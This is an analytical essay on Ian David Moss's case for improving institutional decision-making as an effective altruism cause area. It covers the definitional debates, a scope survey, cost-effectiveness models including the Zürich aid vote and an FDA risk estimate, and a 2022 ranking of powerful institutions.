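# Ian David Moss's case for improving institutional decision-making as an effective altruism cause area

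## What did Ian David Moss mean by improving institutional decision-making?

Improving institutional decision-making (IIDM) means trying to get powerful organisations, such as governments, large companies and foundations, to make decisions more competently and with more people's interests in mind. The phrase comes from effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to find how to do the most good with given resources. From 2020 Ian David Moss, a strategy consultant to foundations and public agencies, argued that this effort deserves attention as a cause in its own right. He and two colleagues, Vicky Clayton and Laura Green, set up a working group to define and study the subject.

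Effective altruists call a broad problem like this a cause area. To decide where to give money or which careers to pursue, they compare cause areas on importance (how much is at stake), tractability (how far effort can change it) and neglectedness (how little others already do about it). 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, applies these tests in *Improving decision making in key institutions*. Its staff judge the possible benefits large and the problem moderately tractable. They guess that between 100 and 1,000 people work full-time on the kinds of intervention they favour. But they add that many more researchers and consultancies work on decision-making in a looser sense, so how neglected the cause looks depends on how broadly it is defined.

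The subject got onto the movement's list through an earlier version of that profile, Jess Whittlestone's *Improving institutional decision-making* (September 2017). She observed that today's institutions look much like the ones that failed in the two world wars, while the disasters they have to prevent could be several orders of magnitude larger. 80,000 Hours' *New problem profile* (2017), which announced her work, opened with the American decision to invade Iraq in 2003. The intelligence services had called it "highly probable" that Iraq held weapons of mass destruction. Policymakers took this to mean near-certainty, though it could as easily have meant 80% or 70%. 80,000 Hours also reported a rival account, in which the government had already decided to invade and that decision shaped the intelligence. Training in probability might help with the first problem but would do little about the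 second, and much of the later argument over Moss's definition depends on which kind of failure is more common.

Moss came to the subject as a consultant. In *AMA* (Moss 2021), a question-and-answer session on the Effective Altruism Forum, he listed clients including the Omidyar Network, the International Rescue Committee and the Australian state of Victoria. He spent more than 18 months working on how the Democracy Fund, an American foundation, made decisions. He trained over 35 of its staff in forecasting and decision analysis, and recommended changes to how it approved nearly $40 million of grants a year. In 2018 he started a Facebook group on improving institutional decision-making, which had almost 900 members by the end of 2020.

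### Six parts of a good decision

In December 2020, Moss, Clayton and Green posted a working definition on the Forum. Moss explained in the comments under *Improving Institutional Decision-Making* that he wrote the first draft. Advance readers then changed it a good deal, so the published text is joint work.

In the post, the three writers use a standard from professional decision analysts called decision quality, which has six components. They set aside the textbook model, in which someone compares the costs and benefits of given options and picks the one with the highest expected value. Decisions inside institutions rarely take that form, and many happen without anyone noticing that there was something to decide.

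| Component | Question to ask |
| --- | --- |
| Framing | Are we clear about which decision we have to make now? |
| Goals and values | What are we trying to achieve, and how do competing goals weigh against each other? |
| Options | What could we do, and what speaks for and against each course? |
| Information | What evidence bears on the choice and could change our minds? |
| Reasoning | How do we put all the considerations together into one judgement? |
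| Commitment | Once we have decided, will we carry it out in full? |

An invented example shows how each component can fail. After a bad influenza winter, a health ministry has a reserve fund to spend. Its officials ask which company should supply new ventilators instead of how to prevent deaths next winter (framing). The minister wants hospitals that look well prepared, the doctors want fewer deaths, and nobody says how much of one to give up for the other (goals). The officials consider three suppliers, but no one has proposed vaccinating care-home staff (options). A regional office has figures showing that most of the deaths happened in care homes, but nobody asks for them (information). The ministry's committee gives one harrowing television report more weight than a year of admissions data (reasoning). It then approves the purchase but leaves the budget office to release the money in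 March, when the winter is over (commitment).

If the next winter turns out mild and few people die, the ministry will look wise, but its decision will still have been a bad one. Decision quality therefore judges a decision by how people made it rather than by its results. The Effective Institutions Project, as the working group renamed itself in 2021, argued in a framework published that August that luck affects results too much for them to be a fair test. It traced the standard to the Strategic Decisions Group, a consultancy that worked on it in the 1980s with Ronald Howard, a pioneer of decision analysis.

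Moss and his colleagues also listed ways to improve decisions, which do not correspond one to one with the components. An institution can map its upcoming decisions and settle who is responsible for each, which helps with framing. It can choose better which decisions deserve its effort. It can also consider a wider range of options, make more accurate predictions, or bring its goals closer to those of effective altruists. Two other items go beyond individual decisions. One is building good practice into new institutions from the start, and the other is changing an institution's environment, such as political incentives, regulation or the way it selects leaders. Nothing on the list deals directly with commitment, which is odd because many sound decisions fail when institutions try to carry them out.

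In his own practice, Moss focused more on the early steps. In his March 2021 answers, he described a tool he called the decision inventory, which a team uses to list the decisions it faces and rank them by importance. He had found that clients generally needed this kind of structure before they could use formal methods for choosing among defined options.

All of this concerns technical quality, which is half of the stated aim. Moss and his colleagues called the other half "EA alignment", the fit between an institution's purposes and the general good as effective altruists understand it. The invented ministry could repair all six faults and become excellent at protecting its own citizens by buying up vaccine that a poorer neighbour needed more. It would then decide well by its own standards, but the world might be worse off. The definition therefore requires both technical quality and EA alignment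 in the most important decisions of the most important decision-making bodies. It also requires the improvement to last. Much other EA work promotes a particular policy, such as an end to factory farming, or helps particular people into good careers, whereas Moss and his colleagues wanted the institution itself to keep the capacity to decide well.

The August 2021 framework cut the six components to four. It kept range of options and accuracy of judgement, and expanded the latter to include an institution's ability to implement its decisions. Framing became part of a broader requirement that attention be roughly proportional to the stakes. The fourth component was whether the people in an institution actually pursue its professed goals. Where staff or leaders care mainly about holding on to power, the Effective Institutions Project suggested treating that as the institution's actual goal.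 This change made incentives part of the definition of a good decision, whereas the 2020 list had placed them among the surrounding conditions.

### Which institutions count

Whittlestone had written of "key institutions" without defining them. The 2020 post made a first attempt, defining them as centrally managed bodies of one or more people that can directly allocate disproportionate funds or set rules, incentives and norms for many others. It left open whether legislatures qualified, since nobody manages them centrally, and whether to study single institutions or whole systems of them.

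In March 2021 a commenter, MichaelA, objected to the word "direct" in the definition because it would exclude think tanks, which set no rules and hand out little money but may change what a government does. It would also exclude research bodies, and might exclude an army, which can destroy rules and norms without setting any. Moss agreed that the definition did not reflect indirect influence well enough.

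Five months later the framework defined an institution as "a formally organized group of people", usually bounded by one legal entity or several connected ones. This includes a particular newspaper but excludes "the media" and "the public". A parliament now seems to qualify, because the framework dropped the requirement of central management. A lone individual no longer qualifies. An institution counts as "key" if its actions can significantly influence the circumstances, attitudes, beliefs or behaviour of a large number of morally relevant beings. Any kind of significant influence is enough, and "morally relevant beings" can include animals and people not yet born.

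### How it differs from good-governance work

Many people worked on institutions before effective altruists took an interest. Efforts to improve constitutions, elections, courts and public administration, and to reduce corruption, are usually called "good governance". Moss seems never to have formally distinguished his own subject from that tradition, so any contrast has to be reconstructed from remarks made in several places.

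The clearest difference is in how people choose which institutions to improve. Moss was asked in March 2021 what others in the field would dispute. He answered that most people who try to improve institutions do not explicitly rank them, beyond asking whether they exist for a mission or for profit. Effective altruists wanted to rank institutions by how much good improving them would do, which he called "quite novel and even a bit radical". For example, a governance specialist might spend her career on one country's courts because she knows that country. On Moss's approach, she would first ask whether improving another institution, such as a foundation or a regulator on another continent, would do more good.

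The 2021 framework groups together very different institutions, including central governments, multinational corporations, media outlets and wealthy philanthropic funders. The Forum's page for the online group *Improving Institutional Decision-Making* adds large nonprofits and impact investors.

Moss also started from decisions themselves, whereas constitutional reformers start from the rules that distribute power. He had spent two decades as an employee and consultant in dozens of mission-driven organisations, and he explained that they had job titles, training and career tracks for strategy, operations, evaluation and leadership. They had almost nothing comparable for decision-making, which is part of all of these, because everyone assumed that people already knew how to do it.

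The contrast with governance reform is not sharp. The levers listed in 2020 include political incentives and the selection of leaders, and the 2021 framework counts anti-corruption measures among its possible interventions. Moss thought effective altruists undervalued people who had done similar work for much longer under other names. He mostly added an order in which to do the work, which governance reformers could adopt without changing fields.

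### The dispute over name and scope

The fullest challenge to the definition came within days from Sam Hilton, who posted on the Forum as weeatquince. Moss addressed weeatquince as Sam and mentioned in the same thread that Sam Hilton had commented. In *APPG for Future Generations past impact review and personal retrospective*, weeatquince (2025) also recalls working as the secretariat of a group in the UK Parliament. Hilton coordinated that group, according to *Sam Hilton*, a profile from CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk.

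Hilton admired the project but doubted its name. He suggested that "good governance" or "institutional reform" might work better if people found "improving institutional decision-making" hard to grasp. He also thought the post relied too much on working out how to improve decisions and then applying the answer to institutions. Starting with how to improve institutions might lead to different proposals.

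Moss replied that the name would stay for now because every alternative had faults too. He called the choice between improving institutions and improving their decisions "something of a false dichotomy", since institutions affect the world through the sum of their decisions, and improving one therefore improves the other. Even work on an organisation's reputation involves decisions about budgets, audiences and staff time.

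This doesn't help anyone decide where to begin, though it is hard to fault as a point about words. Even if everything an institution does is a decision, a reformer with one grant to spend must still choose between training the analysts and changing how the minister gets appointed. Hilton replied similarly that he didn't find it useful to describe everything as decision-making. He added that he had asked for equal emphasis on both and had never asked anyone to choose between them.

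He then said his experience was the "polar opposite" of Moss's. CSER records that he spent five years as a civil service policy adviser, working on nuclear safety and financial stability among other things. He said he had seen a fair amount of advice and tools for deciding well in government, but the incentive to use them was missing. Analysts would do vast amounts of work on the options, and then a leader would choose whatever enriched himself or suited a party donor. If he had to pick, he expected more from improving institutions than from improving decision-making.

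The disagreement here is empirical. Moss had mostly seen charities and foundations where people meant well but lacked method, while Hilton had seen government departments that had method but bad incentives, and both may have been right about the institutions they knew. But governments control so much that Hilton's account matters a great deal to a project meant to start with the most powerful institutions. When another reader asked whether IIDM covered conflicts of interest as well as faulty process, Clayton replied that the working group did not yet know.

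A commenter named sbehmer had taken IIDM to mean better decisions within the existing political system, and had assumed that it excluded voting reform. If the group meant to include such reform, he proposed calling the whole cause "improving institutions", with IIDM as one part. He also doubted that work on either part would do much to inform the other, and questioned what a designer of constitutions would add to a discussion of how civil servants should handle uncertainty. Clayton conceded in March 2021 that the academic fields were far apart. She wrote that she too had first been interested in decision-making, but now thought the subject included how institutions are designed and how they interact. 80,000 Hours also adopted the broader view, and its current profile lists voting reform among the promising options.

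### What 74 respondents thought was in scope

The group also surveyed people on the scope of IIDM for the Effective Institutions Project's *Refining improving institutional decision-making as a cause area*, published in June 2021. Clayton and two collaborators listed 67 topics and grouped them into broad fields. They advertised the survey on the Forum and in the group's Facebook and Slack spaces, and wrote to people who had shown interest or seemed likely to hold strong views, including sceptics. Seventy-four people responded, marking how far each field fell within IIDM.

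| Field | At least somewhat in scope | Fully in scope | Median answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole-institution governance, leadership and culture | 100% | 77% | Fully |
| Group dynamics in decision-making | 100% | 52% | Fully |
| How decisions at all levels are made | 96% | 68% | Fully |
| Using evidence and data | 95% | 60% | Fully |
| Decision support in government and international bodies | 90% | 67% | Fully |
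| Monitoring and improving ongoing performance | 90% | 36% | Mostly |
| Improving knowledge about the future | 86% | 27% | Mostly |
| Individual judgement and decision-making | 84% | 25% | Somewhat |
| Determining goals and strategies | 62% | 23% | Somewhat |

A tenth field, on how institutions interact with one another, covered one of the questions the 2020 post had left open, but it got no overall rating because of an error in the survey.

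The answers favour Hilton's wish for breadth in the dispute over whether to focus on decisions or institutions. Whole-institution governance ranked highest, as did "institutional design / governance" among the single topics, with 85% of those who rated it placing it fully in scope. Individual judgement, the usual focus of work on cognitive bias, ranked near the bottom. Moss guessed that design scored well because rules set early in an institution's life constrain every later reform. He thought chances to change those rules were rare and could have tremendous effects.

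The survey's respondents were self-selected, and about nine in ten considered themselves part of the EA community. Their answers are decent evidence of how interested effective altruists used a term that hardly anyone else uses, but they don't show how civil servants or management scholars would define the field. They also don't show which work does the most good. Two readers pointed out at the time that a topic can be clearly within a field and still be a poor use of money. The count of five fields "fully in scope" is also a little fragile, because group dynamics qualified with 52%, and two or three different answers would have reduced the count to four.

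The written comments may have mattered more than the percentages. Forty-three people commented on the working definition, and a large majority disliked the phrase about increasing "effective altruism alignment". Most feared that outsiders would be suspicious of a movement that tried to align institutions with its own ideology. Several went further and argued that the work should serve an institution's own preferences, which would remove half of the original aim. The Effective Institutions Project kept that half in its August framework but reworded it as "alignment with the public interest". In July 2022, the Forum's reference entry, *Improving institutional decision-making*, still used "effective altruism alignment" to define the cause.

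## Why did he think it deserved priority, and how was it supposed to do good?

Moss and his colleagues made the case for their cause piecemeal, over several posts and comment threads. Put in order, it runs roughly like this:

1. Powerful institutions affect nearly every other problem in the world.
2. Their decisions are often poor, or serve only a narrow group of people.
3. Organisations give little support to decision-making, though everything else they do depends on it.
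4. Few effective altruists work on the problem.
5. Deliberate effort can improve how such institutions decide.
6. So effort here could do an unusual amount of good.

The claim that deliberate effort works is the one the 2020 post itself left open.

The easiest part of Moss's case to accept is that institutions matter, since reducing malaria deaths or the risk of nuclear war soon involves dealing with governments, companies and large funders. Moss and colleagues quoted Whittlestone's claim that better decisions in important institutions could help with almost all other problems. That claim appeals to effective altruists because they disagree about which problem comes first. But a reform that helps slightly with every problem may still do less good than one that greatly reduces malaria.

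The Effective Institutions Project wrote in its August 2021 framework that most institutions prioritise a fairly narrow set of people, though their decisions affect many others. Even institutions with good goals make errors of judgement or fail to imagine better options. In a March 2021 question-and-answer session, Moss gave examples from his consulting. Founders would see a problem, immediately think of a detailed solution such as a software platform, and become so attached to it that they never thought of alternatives. Organisations ran routine analyses that didn't inform any important decision, then settled much bigger questions in one meeting or a memo from the chief executive. They also committed too early, when they could have run an experiment or kept other options open.

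The evidence that decision-making lacks support comes mainly from Moss's two decades in mission-driven organisations. He had never seen another subject so well studied and so plainly relevant get so little support from the organisations that relied on it, which he called "quite a puzzle". Because his experience is limited to his own employers and clients, it is weak evidence about oil companies or defence ministries, which may train people in decision-making much more thoroughly.

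Neglect is harder to judge. Moss and colleagues called the cause underexplored compared with AI safety and animal welfare, and noted that no organisation in the movement was responsible for coordinating it. They also named several groups with EA roots that already did related work, including Czech Priorities, IDinsight and the UK Parliament's group for future generations. Much more work was being done outside the movement, under names such as decision analysis, operations research and change management. They thought these fields had too little contact with each other. Large foundations talk of "strategic learning" and university researchers of "organizational behavior", and institutions that use one vocabulary miss advances described in another. So the neglected task was to connect people and to choose which institutions to work on. This is a smaller gap than the claim about neglect suggests,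 though a small group could hope to fill much of it.

The conclusion that this work could do unusual good also depends on tractability, because high stakes and few competitors don't help if nobody can change the decisions. Moss and colleagues listed whether any interventions could "reliably make a difference at scale" among their most important open questions. They admitted that until someone answered it, nobody could direct donations or careers to the cause with confidence. They planned a review that would separate methods with strong evidence from those with only a good theory behind them, and from those to avoid.

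In 2021, a Forum commenter who had been advising the UK government on how to assess high-impact risks said the work had been "much much easier" than expected, and thought it fairly easy to shift a government's aims. But few ministers lose anything by agreeing to prepare better for disasters, and reforms that threaten someone's budget or power are probably much harder.

### Why the case does not depend on the far future

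Many effective altruists rank causes by their effects on the very long run, a view called longtermism. Moss explained in March 2021 that he was uneasy with this view because he felt there was something "kind of imperialist, or at least foolish" about trying to determine outcomes for a future we know almost nothing about. He added that, judging by research on forecasting, we lack good tools for estimating very improbable events. He had no objection to work on nuclear war or dangerous AI, which are concrete threats within our lifetimes. But he generally doubted that work did more good than handing out malaria bednets if the case for it relied on imagining life more than a few generations ahead.

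When a commenter pressed him, Moss offered a rule of thumb. If an action today would make a huge difference to people hundreds of generations from now, the case for it should still be pretty strong when we count only its effects over the next 100 years. He could think of few exceptions apart from rare natural disasters such as an asteroid strike.

The commenter was not satisfied, and argued that the value of preventing extinction depends on how large and how good the future would be, so we cannot avoid making rough guesses about that. If we knew that humanity would die out in 100 years whatever we did, preventing extinction before then would be worth far less than if a safe century led to a trillion happy years.

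The commenter's reasoning was stronger. Moss's rule helps to show which actions are worth taking, but the dispute was over how those actions compare with bednets, whose benefits mostly arrive within the century.

Someone who rejects longtermism can still accept every step of the case for IIDM, though they may rank the cause lower. Better decisions about health, aid or pandemics help people within a few years. Moss also called longtermist work to prepare society for unforeseen dangers "completely reasonable" and saw a clear connection between it and IIDM. The 2021 framework accordingly lets users aim either to improve wellbeing in the near term or to reduce existential risk, the risk of an event that would permanently and drastically reduce humanity's future potential.

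### Two routes to a better world

In the framework, the Effective Institutions Project turned this general argument into a theory of change, an explanation of how reformers' actions are meant to lead to the result they want. Users first choose what they mean by a better world, then ask how an institution's decisions could bring it closer. The Project saw two ways this could happen.

An institution can make its goals more altruistic by caring about everyone its decisions affect, including people with no power over it. The Project admitted that this idea has limits. Nobody can expect an army to care about foreign citizens as much as its own, and a charity that defends an oppressed group would hardly become more altruistic by weighing the oppressors' interests too.

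An institution can also get better at reaching the goals it already has. A ballot initiative that became law in Zürich in 2019 combined both kinds of improvement. It roughly doubled the city's development aid, so the city did more for people outside it, and it required officials to consider cost-effectiveness research when distributing the money.

Here "better" refers to the Project's four elements of decision quality: agreement between stated and actual goals, attention in proportion to the stakes, a good range of options, and accurate judgement. Stated and actual goals can differ because staff act on the institution's behalf but have their own priorities, which management scholars call the principal-agent problem. Research suggests that professional teams consider too few options when the stakes are high. Consulting the public or deliberately looking for weak points in a plan can produce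 more options.

Reformers can work on these elements through technical or socio-political interventions. Technical interventions make decision-makers more skilled. They include training and prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. Socio-political interventions, such as anti-corruption measures and advocacy campaigns, change incentives and the balance of power. The Project called this division imperfect and said the evidence was stronger for some methods than for others.

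Even a good method fails if nobody uses it. The Project therefore advised reformers to check their plans against COM-B, a model in which people change their behaviour when they have enough capability, opportunity and motivation. Suppose a reformer wants analysts in a health ministry to attach probabilities to their forecasts. A two-day course gives them the capability. They have the opportunity only if someone asks for a forecast before the minister decides, and the motivation only if an unwelcome forecast won't harm their careers. The course alone would probably change nothing. COM-B can help predict whether the ministry will adopt the method, but a method that is adopted can still make the world worse.

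### When competence does harm

A more competent institution can do more harm, as in the invented example of a ministry that buys up a poorer neighbour's vaccine. The Effective Institutions Project warned of this danger in the framework. It recommended technical methods only for institutions that pass a minimal threshold on this risk, which it left users to estimate case by case.

Lizka V (2021), in *Disentangling “improving institutional decision-making”*, examined the problem during an internship at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. Value-neutral work, in Lizka V's terms, improves decision-making without trying to change anyone's aims and without selecting institutions whose aims are already good. Value-oriented work does one or the other. The difference matters because the good an institution does is, very roughly, a product:

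benefit = value alignment × decision quality × other factors

Suppose a charity has an alignment of +3 and a harmful company has −3, and both have a decision quality of 2, so their effects are +6 and −6. If a new forecasting tool raises the decision quality of both to 3, their effects become +9 and −9, and the net effect is still zero. If the company is ten times as large as the charity, the tool leaves the world considerably worse off. Reformers would do good in either case if they gave the tool only to the charity.

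Lizka V considered several ways in which value-neutral work might still do good. Most institutions may already have useful aims, since even a company that seeks only profit may add to economic growth. Better decision-making may also improve institutions' values, or well-meaning institutions may adopt new tools sooner than harmful ones. These arguments did not persuade Lizka V, who pointed out that a few institutions may do overwhelming harm, and that some harmful ones are efficient while many benevolent ones are slow to change. Lizka V concluded that value-oriented work typically has the clearer path to impact. This argument is conceptual, and Lizka V knew of no analysis that weighed the harm from the worst institutions against the good from the rest.

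Moss mostly agreed but defended general tools. He argued in the comments that professional life is so divided into separate circles that a tool open to everyone may in practice spread mainly among well-meaning people. He believed this was happening with Metaculus, an online forecasting platform. This pattern may hold for a while, but his own working group wanted to carry good methods from one circle to another, and the more it succeeded, the less those divisions would protect against misuse.

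He also raised the case of a private health insurer whose stated goal is to keep millions of people healthy but which in practice exploits them to grow. He asked whether a reform that made it live up to that goal would improve its values or its decisions. Lizka V answered that it would improve its values. In the Project's framework, the same reform counts as better decision quality, because agreement between stated and actual goals is one of the four elements. The two routes therefore overlap, since some of what the Project called decision quality is already value-oriented work.

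Moss saw other dangers besides bad goals. In March 2021 he described how controversial outsiders can discredit a reform that would have succeeded without them, and how a new reporting system can take up staff time to produce reports that nobody reads. A botched attempt can also damage relationships and block a better one later. He thought these risks were real but could be managed, above all by working with people who know the institution well.

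### Can reformers change the incentives?

Drawing on his time in government, Hilton objected that leaders overrode good analysis for private or party gain. His objection concerns institutions whose official goals are good. If he was right, the claim that decision-making lacks support is false for some of the most powerful institutions, and more training would only produce more advice for leaders to ignore.

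The socio-political interventions answer part of this. Anti-corruption measures address the motives Hilton described, and the Project's advice to judge an institution by its actual goals should stop a reformer from giving better tools to a corrupt minister. Moss had worked on incentives when he helped the Omidyar Network design accountability systems that rewarded good decision habits instead of results, but the Network had asked for his help. A minister who profits from the present rules has no reason to invite a reformer. A reformer can use COM-B to identify the minister's lack of motivation, but not to work out how to motivate him.

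In such cases the pressure has to come from outside. The Zürich campaigners went directly to the voters, which shows that reformers can do without the consent of those in charge. But they did so in a city with progressive politics, where they expected little backlash.

Hilton's objection also weakens the argument for priority. Moss could say that organisations neglect decision-making as a skill, but he could hardly say the same of corruption or political reform, which have long had their own specialists. The work therefore looks less neglected as it shifts towards incentives, and effective altruists would then mainly add their judgement about which institutions to reform.

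### Issue, audience, product or system

The Effective Institutions Project centred its strategy on that judgement. In 2022 it published a ranking of institutions, with Moss as lead author, and classified existing reform efforts by their theories of change.

Issue-centred reformers work on one problem, such as climate change or nuclear security, and approach institutions when that problem requires it. They know the policy details thoroughly, but officials with wider duties may see them as a narrow interest and be slow to trust them. Audience-centred reformers specialise in one set of decision-makers, such as a single country's policymakers. They can influence those people on many subjects but have little influence elsewhere. Because nobody coordinates which reformers work with which audiences, some very powerful audiences get too little attention.

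Product-centred reformers promote one tool, such as forecasting, a voting method or a transparency rule, to everyone. The tool may be excellent, but it tends to go to whoever wants it most, and it may not suit a complex institution with several problems. Moss had seen the same error in clients who became attached to a solution and lost sight of the problem. He used to ask them to start from the result they wanted and work backwards.

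The Project proposed to add a system-centred approach, which it believed had few if any precedents. Reformers using this approach would look for the best opportunity anywhere, without committing in advance to an issue, audience or tool. In the ranking, most of the opportunity lay in a few largely unrelated institutions, which no single specialist would cover. The Project intended the new approach to work alongside the other approaches and draw on their expertise.

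One commenter did not see how this differed from a mixture of the other three, and asked whether the idea was to study an organisation's structure, needs and incentives with an open mind before choosing a tool. Moss replied that this was basically right. He added that it may be unwise to strengthen an institution with methods such as forecasting if reformers are not confident that its priorities fit those of society. The approach is therefore new mostly in its order of work. Reformers pick an institution by its importance, find out what is wrong with it and whether its goals are acceptable, and then choose a tool.

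The commenter also said that small organisations specialise because they cannot be good at everything, and asked whether the Project would keep experts in every method on call. Moss mostly expected that the Project would not run programmes itself, at least in the near term. Instead, it could bring in funding through its relationships with donors inside and outside the movement, bring in talent through career-advice organisations such as 80,000 Hours, and call on a network of experts and practitioners who study important institutions or work in or around them. It hoped to use these resources to strengthen existing efforts and to find leaders and money for new ones.

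This leaves the last step, getting a particular institution to decide differently, to the people the Project funds or recruits. Another reader asked how anyone would influence Amazon or the office of the American president, and what they would want to change. Moss answered that specific interventions were largely outside the scope of a preliminary analysis and would come later in the year. He was more confident about access, having found on LinkedIn that he shared seven connections with the president's chief of staff, though he had never tried to cultivate them. Shared acquaintances may get a reformer a meeting, but the chief of staff would still need a reason to do something differently afterwards.

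## Which institutions did he rank highest, and how far can the estimates be trusted?

In 2022, Moss led a project at the Effective Institutions Project to rank institutions by how much good reformers could do by improving them. Seven made the top ten both for people's wellbeing over the next ten years and for humanity's survival over the next hundred. They were Amazon, Meta, DeepMind, OpenAI, the Executive Office of the US President, the US National Security Council and the Politburo of the Chinese Communist Party. The Project also estimated that money spent on improving institutions could do 20 to 200 times as much good as money given to the top charities of GiveWell, which searches for the most cost-effective charities. The ranking is believable as a list of powerful institutions, but the estimate of 20 to 200 times is much less trustworthy.

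### The unit and the two models

The calculations follow the August 2021 framework. For people alive now, it measures benefit in wellbeing-adjusted life years, or WELLBYs. People rate their lives from 0 (total misery) to 10 (complete satisfaction), and one WELLBY is one point on that scale for one person for one year. A reform that lifted 1,000 people from 5 to 6 for three years would produce 3,000 WELLBYs. Ratings tend to recover even after major life events, so saving a life usually produces more WELLBYs than improving one. The Project estimated that a WELLBY cost about $25 through anti-malaria work and $250 through cash given to poor households.

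Researchers have not settled how good a measure the WELLBY is. The Unjournal's *Pivotal Questions Initiative* asks how reliable it is compared with other measures, and how best to convert between them.

For the long-run future, the Project used percentage points of existential risk rather than WELLBYs. It kept the two units separate because adding up WELLBYs would typically rank a huge population with mediocre lives above a smaller one with great lives.

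If a reformer already has a plan for a particular institution, the framework offers a specific-strategy model. In outline:

value for money = (expected benefit − expected harm) ÷ cost

The benefit depends on how much the change would achieve, how long it would last, and how much the reformer's involvement raises its chance of success. The harm includes the risk that a failed attempt crowds out a better one, or that a successful one helps the institution serve its own people at everyone else's expense. The cost covers only the resources the reformer adds, including staff time.

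If nobody has a plan yet, the generic-strategy model gives a rough upper bound on the good that one could do:

upper bound = WELLBYs at stake × share that reform could gain × share that others would not gain anyway

The WELLBYs at stake are the gap between the best and the worst that the institution could plausibly do over ten years. Suppose a health agency has 10 million WELLBYs at stake in an ordinary year and 1 billion in a pandemic year, and each year has a 1% chance of a pandemic. Over ten years, the expected stakes are 99 million from ordinary years and 100 million from pandemic years. If reform raised the agency's performance from 50 to 60 on a scale of 0 to 100, it would gain a tenth of the total, or about 20 million. If other reformers would have achieved half of this anyway, about 10 million remain, and half of those come from a pandemic that probably won't happen in those ten years.

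The existential-risk version starts instead from the amount of risk that depends on the institution's actions. Neither version subtracts accidental harm, because such harm depends on a plan's details.

### Zürich, before and after the vote

The Project tried out the specific-strategy model on the 2019 vote that raised Zürich's development aid. It estimated that the new law would generate 700 to 25,000 WELLBYs a year and last for decades. The extra aid came to roughly $4 million a year, which would generate about 16,000 WELLBYs if given as cash transfers. The estimate therefore ranges from aid that achieves very little to aid that is somewhat better than cash.

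The Effective Altruism Foundation, which started the campaign, had given it a 9% chance of success while raising money for it. Without the Foundation, the chance would have been roughly zero. The Project added as many as 1,500 WELLBYs for similar votes that the campaign might inspire elsewhere, and subtracted at most 80 for the risk that a badly run campaign would discourage other cities.

| Use of $100,000 | Range in WELLBYs | Median |
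| --- | --- | --- |
| Zürich campaign | 40 to 10,000 | 1,600 |
| Cash transfers | 180 to 900 | 400 |
| Anti-malaria work | 1,500 to 8,500 | 4,000 |

By this estimate, the campaign did better than cash but, at the median, less than half as well as anti-malaria work. Much of the shortfall comes from the 9% forecast, which the Project kept in the model even though the campaigners had since won.

The Foundation's own account, *EAF’s ballot initiative doubled Zurich’s development aid*, takes the victory as given and reaches a far better result, estimating that each dollar spent raised the equivalent of $1.40 to $50 for GiveWell's top charities. This range already allows for Zürich probably spending the money less well than GiveWell would, since much of it was expected to go to large local charities.

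The Project's method is better for deciding whether to fund the next campaign, because that decision requires odds that include the campaigns that fail. But it undervalues what the Zürich campaign achieved. Counting the win as certain would raise the direct benefit about elevenfold, making the campaign more cost-effective than anti-malaria work even though it cost about $220,000 instead of the $100,000 forecast.

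The plan and its odds also changed a great deal during the campaign, and a model that needs a single figure for the chance of success handles such changes badly. The campaigners first asked the city to raise its aid budget from $3 million to $87 million a year. The city council objected, and they came to think that this proposal had less than a 1% chance. One of them then presented the case to the council's financial commission, and the council drafted a smaller counterproposal that kept the requirement to consider cost-effectiveness. *EAF’s ballot initiative doubled Zurich’s development aid* gives the forecast for that version as 77%, and almost 70% of voters approved it.

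### The FDA and a range that doesn't fit

For the generic-strategy model, the Project took the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines and oversees food safety. It asked how much of the existential risk over the next century might depend on the agency's decisions. The highest estimates were:

| Source of risk | Risk over the century | Share the FDA could influence | Percentage points |
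| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pandemics | 3% | 5% | 0.150 |
| Collapse of the food system | 1% | 0.5% | 0.005 |
| Everything else | 16% | 0.1% | 0.016 |
| Total | | | 0.171 |

The Project guessed that deliberate reform could remove 60% of this, because the public wants the FDA to make good decisions and because relatively simple measures, such as scenario planning, might help a lot. It expected other reformers to achieve half of that reduction anyway. New work could therefore remove at most 0.171 × 0.6 × 0.5, or about 0.05 percentage points. This figure is right only if every input is at its highest.

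The Project added that the true figure was more likely between 0.0001 and 0.001 points, but this doesn't follow from its own inputs. It had put the more plausible chance of the FDA determining humanity's future at about 1 in 10,000, or 0.01 points. Multiplying that by 0.6 and 0.5 gives 0.003, three times the top of the stated range. A result inside the range would require a chance between 1 in 300,000 and 1 in 30,000. The geometric midpoint of the lowest and highest totals would also fall in that range, but the Project didn't mention using it.

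Since all the inputs are guesses, an error of this size would hardly change a decision about the FDA. But it suggests that nobody checked the arithmetic very closely, even though the example was meant to teach others the method.

### From 1,207 institutions to thirteen

To find candidates for the ranking, the Effective Institutions Project merged existing lists of employers, foundations, universities and companies, then added government agencies and political parties. This produced 1,207 names. It also used an inventory of 55 global commissions to see which institutions their members came from. Finally, it asked 92 experts to nominate the world's most powerful or influential institutions, and 30 replied, including ambassadors, foundation executives and journalists.

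Institutions with two nominations or links to four commissions went on a shortlist of 77, and the team added a few more by judgement. It managed to profile 41 of them, in three to five pages each. Authors with no special knowledge wrote 24 of the profiles from desk research. The other 17 had a knowledgeable author, an outside reviewer or both, but none had several outside reviewers.

Moss and three colleagues then turned the profiles into a model with more than 1,700 variables. The whole exercise took 250 to 300 hours, on what Moss described as essentially a $25,000 grant. Even if all those hours had gone into the variables, each would have received less than eleven minutes on average.

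| Institution | Top ten for | Main points in its favour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | Both | Leads the world in cloud computing; few effective altruists work on it |
| Politburo | Both | Sets policy for 1.4 billion people; often seeks advice from Chinese think tanks |
| DeepMind | Both | Aims to build AI that can match people across many intellectual tasks; has staff with EA ties |
| Meta | Both | Decides what 3.5 billion users see |
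| OpenAI | Both | Has the same aim as DeepMind; had only about 250 staff |
| Executive Office of the US President | Both | Advises a president with vast powers; can change its structure easily |
| US National Security Council | Both | Shapes American security policy with a few hundred staff |
| Google | Next 10 years | Has several products with billions of users |
| State Council of China | Next 10 years | Runs economic policy; actively seeks expert advice |
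| World Health Organization | Next 10 years | Works directly with health officials in over 150 countries |
| Alphabet | Next 100 years | Owns Google and DeepMind |
| European Union | Next 100 years | Makes rules that often spread to other countries |
| US Congress | Next 100 years | Controls federal budgets and laws |

The Project's summary names only six institutions as common to both top tens and leaves out the Politburo. The Project thought people and organisations inside China were better placed to work on that one. Some of the thirteen institutions overlap, since the National Security Council belongs to the Executive Office, and Alphabet owns two of the others. To avoid counting the same influence twice, the team tried to credit a parent body only with its direct power over the smaller one, such as choosing its leader.

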